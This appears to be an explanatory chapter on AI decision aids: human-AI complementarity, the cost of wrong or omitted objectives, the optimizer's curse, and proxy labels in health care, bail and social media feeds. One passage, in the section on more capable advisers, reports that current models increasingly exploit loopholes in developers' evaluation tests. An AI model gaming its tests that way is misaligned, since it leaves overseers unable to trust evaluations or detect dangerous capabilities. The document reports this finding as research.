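When a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, doctors must repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an aid for these decisions. The aid finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, groups them by the treatment they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate of death in hospital. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

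The experiment used only complex cases. The researchers wrote six case descriptions based on real patients. Each of 228 critical-care physicians in the United States worked through four to six of them, choosing among 14 to 16 treatment plans. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice and withheld the advice in one randomly chosen case.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
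|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. But no kind of advice led to significantly different results from no advice, though the recommendation came fairly close (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation helped. The researchers had originally planned to analyse ratings of each decision on a seven-point scale. In that analysis, the advantage of seeing a recommended treatment over seeing options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

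Physicians with a recommendation chose optimally far more often than they would have by following it, partly because they adapted it. When the recommendation was poor, they tended to move to a neighbouring plan, often by keeping the aid's fluid plan and changing the vasopressors. In those cases, neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. A few physicians wrote that the aid had made them think harder about the patient. Guo and colleagues' framework doesn't cover adapted recommendations, because it allows the user only two answers, her own and the aid's. A physician who finds a better third plan could therefore score above its benchmark.

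A plan counted as optimal if no other plan for the same patient scored higher. The scores came from five experienced critical-care physicians, who did not see the aid's output and rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). If their ratings of a plan differed by more than three points, they discussed it and agreed on a score. Otherwise the researchers used the median. Each patient had between one and four optimal plans.

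This standard is fairer than checking whether the patient died, because the panel worked from the same case descriptions as the participants. But it assumes that the objective is to help the patient, as those five doctors understood it. Sivaraman and colleagues call the ratings an imperfect proxy for survival, and a patient may want more than survival. One case describes a man with metastatic pancreatic cancer who has refused resuscitation and intubation but otherwise wants aggressive treatment, so that he can go home and spend time with his family. The rating scale doesn't specify how much weight to give time at home, and the aid considers only deaths in hospital. Three participants said they wanted the aid to consider goals other than survival.

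The figure of 31.8% could therefore reflect either kind of fault. The aid's estimates of the risk of death may be wrong, or the panel may have wanted something other than the lowest death rate in hospital. The researchers favour the first explanation, since complex cases are harder to predict, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The percentage of optimal choices also doesn't distinguish a second-best plan from a dangerous one, whereas regret would. When the researchers also counted plans that scored at least 6, the results were similar.

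### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Across many experiments, people with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the improvement over people alone "human augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for doing better than both people alone and AI alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the newest review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the two. The same researchers' 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found corresponding differences of 0.64 and −0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 106 experiments pooled in the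 2024 review. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI.

The better of the two is the rational baseline, so people on average fall below it, as Maya did. But the reviews can't show how far people fall below the benchmark, and a loss relative to the baseline can have different causes. People may be wasting a valuable second opinion, or there may be almost nothing to gain from one. In their third reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found almost nothing to gain in an experiment by Lai and Tan, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained little by ever choosing their answers over the AI's. In such an experiment, almost any use of human judgment lowers the score.

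The shortfall in the new review comes from 171 of its 1,955 comparisons, drawn from 54 experiments. Removing the outliers shrinks it from 0.35 to 0.20, but it remains significant. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular aid. The average also combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn are not equivalent for practical decisions. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. This suggests that advising on every case may be a poor way to use an AI, but the comparison is exploratory and doesn't show cause and effect.

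### Counting the user's time

None of these scores includes the effort of using the aid. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) argue in *The Value of AI Advice* that developers should judge an aid by how much it improves on what the expert achieves alone, after subtracting the time and effort she spends dealing with its advice. Advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts her, and that is also when it takes up her time. They compare this to having two radiologists read each image, which improves accuracy but is not widespread in the United States because of its cost.

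Maya's aid raises her earnings by $30, and its advice contradicts her judgment 400 times. If she spends a minute on each disagreement and values her time at 10 cents a minute, the disagreements cost her $40 and she would be better off without the aid. At 5 cents a minute, they cost her $20 and the aid leaves her $10 better off. With an aid that gave no advice on blurred images, she would face only 200 disagreements. If she handled the sharp images as before, she would earn $810, and even at 10 cents a minute this aid would leave her $70 better off than having no aid.

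Like Noti and Chen's experiment, the method of Wolczynski and colleagues centers on giving advice selectively. Their aid learns where a particular expert tends to be wrong and how likely she is to accept a correction, and it withholds advice that is not expected to be worth her time. A model that is less accurate on its own can then be the better adviser, if it does well on the cases she tends to get wrong. In their tests, this kind of aid added more value than the alternatives, and the kind most common in practice caused the largest losses. The tests used real data but simulated how the experts responded to advice. A real version would also need records of each expert's decisions, confidence and responses to advice, which many workplaces don't have.

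Subtracting the user's time also changes the objective. The aid in Chen and colleagues' example would score well on this measure because it saved the doctor so much effort, even though it left her patients worse off. A hospital that scores advisers this way has to decide how many minutes of a doctor's time are worth one missed case, and patients may disagree with the number it chooses.

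## How much does a wrong objective cost the user?

Maya lost money because of how she used the aid's answers. A user who follows an aid perfectly can also lose if its stated objective differs from the user's own goal. The user loses nothing when the same option is best under both, but in other cases would have been better off without the aid.

### The most it can cost

Suppose the aid's objective overvalues or undervalues every option by at most e, compared with the user's own expected utility. Following the aid then costs her at most 2e. To see why, write V for an option's value to the user and W for the value the aid gives it:

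V(best) ≤ W(best) + e ≤ W(recommended) + e ≤ V(recommended) + 2e

The first and last steps hold because V and W never differ by more than e, and the middle step holds because the aid recommends the option with the highest W. So the best option is worth at most 2e more to her than the recommended one.

The loss can reach this limit with only two laptops. Suppose one is worth 10 to the shopper and the other 8, and the aid undervalues the better one by 1 and overvalues the worse one by 1. Both then score 9, so the aid may recommend the worse one, in which case she loses 2. If the worse laptop were worth 8.01, the aid would recommend it, and she would lose 1.99.

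*Retain or Consolidate?* (2026), a paper on memory in AI agents, calls this bound standard. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends it to repeated choices and proves that the extended bound is tight. For example, if each day's utility counts 1% less than the previous day's, an error of up to e per day can reduce total utility by up to 200e. If each day's utility is between 0 and 1, the total is at most 100, and an error of 0.05 per day could reduce it by 10.

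Errors don't usually combine in the worst possible way. Tětek and colleagues also consider two options that differ by exactly 2e, where the aid's value for each is independently and equally likely to be e too high or e too low. The options tie only if the better one's value is too low and the worse one's is too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Choosing the worse option loses 2e, so the average loss is at most e/2.

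The bound also implies that the aid always recommends the best option if that option is better than every other by more than 2e. But this holds only if the error is at most e for every option the aid might recommend. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that learn from memory, points out that a low average error in testing doesn't show that the error is this small for every option.

A tighter bound holds for Tom. Suppose an aid uses a treatment loss of 1 when his is 4. It overvalues treatment by 3 and values no treatment correctly, so the original bound allows a loss of up to 6. But subtracting 1.5 from the aid's value for both options would leave its advice unchanged. Treatment would then be valued 1.5 too high and no treatment 1.5 too low, so Tom can lose at most 3. He loses almost 3 if his probability of disease is just above 0.1, because he accepts a treatment loss of 4 to avoid an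 expected loss of about 1.

But a large e doesn't show that the advice is bad. The hospital aid that minimised spending worked in thousands of dollars, and its advice was still perfect for Rosa. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) proposes measures that standardise two objectives before comparing them, and proves that these measures limit the worst-case regret from below as well as from above. A large difference on these measures therefore means that the wrong objective could do serious harm in some situation.

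### Why small errors usually cost little

The worst case for Tom occurs when the probability of disease is just above 0.1, and most patients' probabilities aren't near that. Suppose all the clinic's patients have Tom's losses, their probabilities of disease are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an aid estimates those probabilities correctly. The aid still uses a treatment loss of 1, so it recommends treatment at probabilities above 0.1 when it should do so only above 0.4.

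Patients whose probability p is below 0.1 or above 0.4 get the right advice. A patient between those thresholds accepts a loss of 4 from treatment to avoid an expected loss of 10p, so his regret is 4 − 10p. This falls from 3 at p = 0.1 to 0 at p = 0.4, and averages 1.5. Since 30% of patients are in this range, the average regret over all patients is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45.

The same calculation works for other errors. If the aid's treatment loss is wrong by d, a fraction d/10 of patients get the wrong advice, and their average regret is d/2. The average cost per patient is

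(d/10) × (d/2) = d²/20

| Treatment loss the aid uses (true value 4) | Patients with wrong advice | Largest regret | Average regret over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 30% | 3 | 0.45 |

The loss grows with the square of the error because a larger error affects more patients and increases the average loss among them. When the error is small, the only patients who get the wrong advice are those for whom the two options are nearly equal. The formula gives the same loss if the aid's number is too high by the same amount, so using 7 would also give a loss of 0.45. Losses often change little near the best choice, and v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) described optima as "inevitably quite flat" in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*.

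A developer therefore doesn't need to know Tom's loss from treatment very precisely if the patients' probabilities are well spread out. If every patient had a probability of 0.2, a small change in the treatment loss used by the aid could change the advice for all of them. An aid that used a treatment loss of 2.1 would give everyone the right advice. One that used 1.9 would recommend treatment to everyone, and each patient would lose 4 instead of 2.

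### Leaving something out

A user can lose more when the objective omits something they care about. Nadia has $10,000 a year left after her fixed bills. She spends $2,000 on travel and $5,000 on the upkeep of her old house, and the other $3,000 goes to bank fees and forgotten subscriptions. She asks a budgeting app to get her as much travel as she can afford, and she follows its recommendations.

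Suppose a user's utility is √x + √y, where x is her spending on travel and y her spending on upkeep, in thousands of dollars. The square roots mean that each extra thousand spent on either one adds less utility than the one before. She can spend at most $10,000 in total, so x + y ≤ 10, and the app's stated objective includes only x.

| | Travel | Upkeep | Wasted | Nadia's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
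| Before the app | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.65 |
| The app has removed the waste | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| It starts to cut upkeep | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| No upkeep is left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the app helps her a great deal by cancelling the subscriptions and fees, which gives her the best budget she could have. After that, it can pay for more travel only by taking money from upkeep, and each further cut hurts her more than the last. The final thousand dollars of upkeep is worth 1 to her, while the extra thousand of travel it pays for is worth 0.16. She doesn't become worse off than when she started until travel reaches about $9,700, so someone who checked on her earlier would have concluded that the app was working.

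The final budget gives her 1.31 less utility than the best one. This loss is within the 2e bound, but the bound is too loose to be reassuring. If the app scores budgets by √x, which ranks them in the same order as x, its score leaves out up to 3.16 of utility from upkeep. Adding the best constant to the score only reduces e to 1.58, so the bound still allows a loss of 3.16.

Giving upkeep too little weight would do much less harm than omitting it. An app that maximised √x + 0.5√y would spend 8 on travel and 2 on upkeep, leaving Nadia only 0.23 worse off. Omitting upkeep would do no harm if travel and upkeep didn't compete for the same money. If 5 were set aside for upkeep in an account the app couldn't touch, the app would spend only the other 5 on travel.

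### How bad can an omission get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about omitted goods. Their model has a person who wants several things and a robot that changes the world to increase only some of them. They assume the following:

- The person's utility rises continuously with every good, and the robot's objective rises continuously with every good it includes.
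- All the goods draw on a common limit, as travel and upkeep draw on Nadia's $10,000.
- The robot keeps improving its objective, through states that are possible, until it reaches the maximum or gets as close to it as anyone likes. If there is no maximum, it increases the objective without end.
- For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded region. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

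Under these assumptions, the person's utility can end up below any given level if at least one omitted good can fall far enough. This holds whichever goods the objective omits and however the robot pursues it. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the fourth assumption fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

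Diminishing returns are often enough to satisfy the fourth assumption. It holds if each good contributes separately to utility and resource use, if increasing a good always uses resources at or above some minimum rate, and if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the good increases. The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only two of these in its objective. Whichever two they choose, total utility rises at first and eventually falls below its starting level.

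Nadia's loss has a limit because spending on upkeep can't fall below zero. Omitting savings would be more dangerous, since an app that ignored them could recommend one loan after another. The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops. A person may ignore an aid's advice, or follow it only until the waste is gone, so the theorem describes what happens to someone who keeps following it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every omitted good constant, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is also a gain for the person. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when the set of goods is large and unknown. Nadia could lock her upkeep account because she knew upkeep mattered, so she could also have told the app about it.

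### Disappointment with the right objective

A recommendation can disappoint the user even if the aid's objective is exactly hers. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose an aid estimates the value of three options that are all worth 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, because an option is more likely to rank first if the aid has overestimated it. A user who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets 0.

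The user's regret is zero, since no other option was better. If the true values are 1 apart, the aid picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a faulty simulation, which *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". It moves each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind, and moves unreliable estimates further. Suppose the true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The adjustment then halves an estimate whose error also has a standard deviation of 1, and cuts an estimate to a fifth if its error has a standard deviation of 2. A less reliable estimate of 3 becomes 0.6 and a more reliable estimate of 2 becomes 1, so the aid should recommend the second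 option. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment lowers the high estimates but doesn't change the ranking.

Better data reduces this forecasting problem, but better data about flights and hotels would not add upkeep to the objective of Nadia's app.

### When a more capable adviser does more harm

With random errors, the user gains from a wider search even though her disappointment grows. Suppose the true values and the aid's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate out of 3 has an average true value of 0.60, and the highest out of 100 has an average true value of 1.77. In both cases, the aid's unadjusted estimate for that option averages twice the true value, so her disappointment also rises from 0.60 to 1.77.

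When an aid's objective omits something the user values, a wider search can leave the user worse off. Suppose the shopper's aid looks only for low weight and a low price. This works tolerably in a shop where every laptop functions. On a resale site, one listing in 1,000 is a laptop sold for parts, with no battery or drive. Such a laptop is lighter and cheaper than any that works, so the aid recommends one whenever it finds one. The chance of that is about 0.4% if the aid checks 4 listings and about 98% if it checks 4,000. The aid's average error per listing is the same in both searches, so a low average error gives the user little protection.

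A more skilful app can do the same kind of damage. A simple budgeting app that could only find forgotten subscriptions would leave Nadia with a utility of 4.47. A more skilful one that could also work out which repairs to cancel would leave her with 3.16, even though it would do twice as well on its own objective by giving her $10,000 of travel instead of $5,000.

But more capability can make a wrong objective less harmful. As the clinic aid's forecasts approach certainty, it assigns fewer patients probabilities between 0.1 and 0.4, the only range in which the error in the treatment loss leads to bad advice. More capability is dangerous mainly when it makes an aid better at finding options, because the objective may badly overvalue the new ones.

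Evidence from current AI systems indirectly supports the same conclusion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often exploit loopholes in the tests developers use to evaluate them, scoring well without doing what the tests were meant to measure. They are concerned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, and they don't measure harm to people who take a model's advice.

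### How much protection is the power to refuse?

A decision aid needs the user's consent, unlike the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. If Nadia can correctly compare each recommendation with what she would do otherwise, the aid can't leave her worse off. If the app proposes the final budget, with no upkeep, in one step, she refuses and keeps her utility of 3.65. She still misses the best budget, which would have given her 4.47, because she doesn't learn what a good recommendation would be by refusing a bad one.

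She does better if the app proposes changes of $1,000 at a time and she compares each with her current budget. She accepts until she has $5,000 for travel and $5,000 for upkeep, and refuses the next change because it would lower her utility from 4.47 to 4.45. If she compared each proposal with her original budget instead, she would keep accepting until only $1,000 was left for upkeep.

Tom's position is harder, even though he knows that his loss from treatment is 4 and that the aid recommends treatment above 0.1. Suppose, as before, that the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the aid displays only "treat" or "don't treat". When he sees "treat", his average probability of disease is 0.55, so his average loss would be 5.5 if he refused and 4 if he accepted. He should therefore always accept. Some of those recommendations are wrong for him, but he can't tell which, so being able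 to refuse doesn't reduce his average regret of 0.45. He is still better off with the aid, since his average loss is 3.65, compared with 4 without it.

Refusing recommendations starts to help when the aid's objective is further from the user's goal. If Tom's loss from treatment were 6, following the aid would give him an average loss of 5.45. He should then refuse every "treat" recommendation, which would bring his average loss down to 5, the same as with no aid. An aid with the right objective would bring it down to 4.2. A user who understands both the aid and his own goal can always ignore the aid, but he then gives up the information in its recommendations.

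This protection fails when the user can't see what the objective left out. Suppose Nadia judges the state of her house by looking at it, and the roof looks the same for years after she stops maintaining it. She values the house as if she were still spending $5,000 a year on upkeep. Each new budget seems better to her than the last, so she has no reason to refuse any of them. At the end she believes her utility is 5.40 when it is 3.16.

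Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the person in their model a similar power. At regular intervals, she sees the state of the world and can switch the robot off or give it a new objective. Without further assumptions, the policy with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing, because before her next check it could destroy a great deal of a good that its objective omits for a tiny gain in one that it includes.

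A better result follows from assuming that the robot never wastes resources, so that whatever it takes from an omitted good goes into the included ones. The person then includes in the objective the goods that would currently bring her the most utility per unit of resources. Near the current state, any gain in those goods makes her better off overall. She can keep improving her situation by updating the objective as her priorities change, provided the robot doesn't change things too quickly for her to react.

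Travel is the right objective for Nadia at first, because when she spends only $2,000 on it, another $1,000 of travel is worth more to her than another $1,000 of upkeep. When she spends $5,000 on each, the two are worth the same, and she should stop the app or tell it about the house. She can do this in time only if she knows the true state of the house each time she checks, which the model assumes. If she learns about the house's condition from a leak, she can refuse the next budget, but the roof is already damaged.

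## What happens when the objective is a measurable stand-in for the goal?

Nadia's budgeting app left out the upkeep of her house because it had no information about the house. Often, though, a developer knows what the aid should optimize for but can't include it because it isn't in the data. The developer then uses a proxy, something measurable that usually rises and falls with the goal.

Some goals depend on facts that are never recorded. A welfare office that wants to catch fraud needs to know which claimants meant to deceive it, but its files show only which claims contained mistakes. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used those mistakes as its measure of fraud, and so counted honest mistakes as well.

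Other goals take years to observe. A medical school wants students who will do well, but training a model on its past admissions decisions is quicker than waiting to see how students perform. St George's medical school trained such a model, then dropped it because it had learned to screen out women and racial minorities. In hiring, people may not agree on what counts as success, so developers use earlier hiring decisions instead.

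In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. When the label is a proxy for the goal, a model can predict it very well and still give bad advice.

### Predicting cost to find the sick

Large American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product of this kind. Unusually for outsiders, they could see its inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later outcomes. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

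The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to forecast their medical costs in the next. It did not use race as an input. In the health system studied, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme. The software also referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

The cost forecasts were good. Among 49,618 patients, Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

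The reason is that cost measures the care people receive, which depends on their access to care as well as their need for it. Everyone in the study had insurance, but a patient may still lack transport, childcare or time off work. Some patients also distrust doctors, or get worse treatment from them. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients.

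Suppose each chronic condition leads to $4,000 of care a year for patients who can easily see a doctor and $3,000 for patients who can't. If a programme accepts everyone whose forecast cost is at least $12,000 a year, patients in the first group will qualify with three conditions, but those in the second will need four. A better model of cost wouldn't help, because even perfect forecasts would reproduce the difference in care.

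The error is in the objective, as it was with the clinic aid tuned for accuracy. A hospital that checked the forecasts against its bills would have found nothing wrong. A lawyer might have found nothing wrong either, since the algorithm had broken no regulator's rules, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Cost was still a reasonable first choice, because sicker patients cost more on average and one aim of the programmes is to save money. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

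### What a different label changed

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes this rise to changing the label from cost to illness, but no model produced it. The simulation compared patients by the conditions they turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

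Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the label by training three models in the same way on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
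|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The starting figure differs from 17.7% because it comes from the researchers' own cost model, which they trained on the hospital's data. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, so a developer who looked only at those measures could have thought the choice of label hardly mattered.

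The doctors who had the final say corrected very little of the harm from the software's scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The doctors could have undone much of the harm by choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, which would have raised the share to 26.9%.

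The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. Ideally, the programme would enrol the patients it would help most, and health systems assume these are the sickest. In the Indian trial of calls to new mothers, the models predicted how each woman would behave with and without a call, which is closer to predicting who would benefit. These predictions also require data on people who got the help and people who didn't.

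When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

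That result comes from the manufacturer's records, and the researchers said they hoped a later version of the product would be corrected. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reported that they also offered free help to other organisations. In a later talk about this work, which appears in SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the speaker reported bias "almost everywhere we looked", including in disease prediction and operational decisions. The slide gives no counts of the systems that were biased or those that have since changed.

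### Judges who weigh more than one outcome

A proxy can also make an aid look better than the people it advises. Suppose a judge can release one of two defendants before trial. If released, Ben has a 30% chance of missing his court date and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime. Carl's chances are 20% and 5%. The judge thinks a violent crime is 20 times as bad as a missed court date. The expected harm is 0.3 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.5 from releasing Ben and 0.2 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.2 from releasing Carl, so she releases Ben.

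An algorithm designed only to reduce missed court dates would release Carl. Over 1,000 such pairs, the algorithm's choices would lead to 200 missed dates instead of the judge's 300, but also to 50 violent crimes instead of 10. A researcher who counted only missed dates would conclude that the algorithm had outperformed the judge by a third.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call this the problem of omitted payoffs, because the judge cares about outcomes that the score leaves out. They had to rule it out when they studied whether an algorithm that predicted failure to appear in court could improve bail decisions in New York City.

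The researchers had no data on what jailed defendants would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. Everyone still free under this rule had actually been released, so the records show what they did. The comparison has to be made at equal release rates because jailing more defendants leaves fewer free to commit crimes.

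They then looked at outcomes that the algorithm had not learned to predict. Violent crime fell when the algorithm chose, as did every other category of crime. It should have risen if judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence, as in the example. They also found that the algorithm could reduce crime while reducing racial disparities, another goal judges might have had. In one simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

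This is good evidence that the judges made prediction errors and were not just pursuing broader goals. But the test covers only the payoffs the researchers could measure. A judge may have released a defendant because he was a child's only carer, which would not appear in any crime figure. The results also come from simulations, and real judges may not follow the algorithm's advice.

The records are a further weakness because they show arrests, not all crimes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that arrests tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. Checking several kinds of crime doesn't remove this bias if the data for all of them come from arrests.

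### What people click and what they say they want

A social media feed can also be seen as a decision aid, since it ranks posts and leaves users to decide what to read. The platform can't observe how much a post was worth to someone, but it can record every click, reply and pause. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes.

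*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared a feed that maximised engagement with feeds based on what young adults said they wanted. The stated-preference feeds resembled the engagement feed less than a random ordering did. If clicks were just a noisy measure of what these people wanted, the two rankings should have agreed more than chance. The difference was largest at the top of the feed, where the engagement ranking put engagement ahead of trustworthiness. It necessarily shrank further down because both rankings drew on the same limited pool of posts.

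*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an earlier audit of Twitter, provided more direct evidence about feeds in ordinary use. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order and said, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

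The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose, even though people in earlier randomised experiments at Twitter spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

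Researchers still disagree about whether clicks or survey answers are closer to the user's goal. One argument for clicks is that people act on their real interests, while their survey answers may describe the person they would like to be. Researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme videos. As Milli and colleagues recount, later studies found that viewers often reached these videos through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, so at least some viewers were seeking them out deliberately.

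The argument against clicks is that people make them quickly and often without thinking. Someone can read an infuriating post to the end, reply to it and still wish they hadn't been shown it. To separate deliberate choices from such reactions, Milli and colleagues' audit compared the tweets the algorithm selected for each person with tweets from accounts that person had chosen to follow. The researchers then asked each person for a considered opinion on each tweet.

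Ranking posts by users' stated wishes can also cause problems. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's politics. In the 2026 study of young adults, however, participants' own feeds exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement feed did, and participants said they wanted diverse perspectives. The two results may be compatible, because the 2026 feeds drew on a politically mixed pool, while much of what Twitter users see comes from accounts they follow.

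The result also depends on what users are asked. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), one study ranked feeds by users' answers to a survey of their personal values. Another gave users a slider from −1 to 1 for each value, because people may not want their feeds to match their values. For example, a woman who values achievement highly may not want to read about other people's promotions.

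For political posts, the audit's evidence favours stated wishes, since people gave them about particular tweets they had just read. But nobody will rate every post, whereas clicks are available for all of them. One compromise, which Milli and colleagues describe, is to count passive engagement only where it is consistent with what users say they want and helps predict it. Another is to measure whether people come back, on the theory that they will return less often to a feed they regret reading. Users' clicks on an approval button are also only a proxy for whether an answer helped them.

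### How to detect a bad proxy

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health software by comparing its scores with several measures of health, separately for Black and White patients. Checking costs could not have revealed it. The measures were chronic conditions, blood pressure, diabetes severity, cholesterol, kidney failure and anaemia. On every measure, Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score.

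Combining several measures is most useful when they don't share the same weakness. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs, so a count of diagnoses can understate that patient's illness too. A blood test is less affected, although someone still has to order it.

A proxy that correlates strongly with the goal can still give biased estimates, according to *proxymate* (2026), which describes a tool for checking proxies at Meta. Suppose the people who most enjoy a news site also click most. A redesign then forces everyone to click twice to open an article. Clicks go up and enjoyment goes down, but the keenest readers still click most, so the correlation remains high.

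The tool's developers divide the checks into four levels:

- whether the people for whom the goal has been measured represent everyone else
- whether the proxy is accurate for each person
- whether it leads to the right decision overall
- whether it still works in a new setting

The redesigned news site could pass the first two checks and fail the third.

Checking by subgroup matters because errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose an aid underestimates the risk of the sickest third of patients by 6 percentage points and overestimates everyone else's by 3, so its average error is zero. If half of Black patients and 30% of White patients are in the sickest third, the aid underestimates Black patients' risk by 1.5 points on average and overestimates White patients' by 0.3. Yet it makes the same error for equally sick Black and White patients, so the remedy is to correct its forecasts for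 the very sick. If its errors also differed between equally sick Black and White patients, that correction would not be enough.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart. Its audit sorts patients into groups whose characteristics predict the outcome in similar ways. It learns the groups from one set of patients and measures the aid's errors on another, so that the chance results that suggested a group don't also count as evidence of error in it. In 15 of 17 simulations where the researchers had planted an error affecting one demographic group, the audit located the error better than the strongest alternative method.

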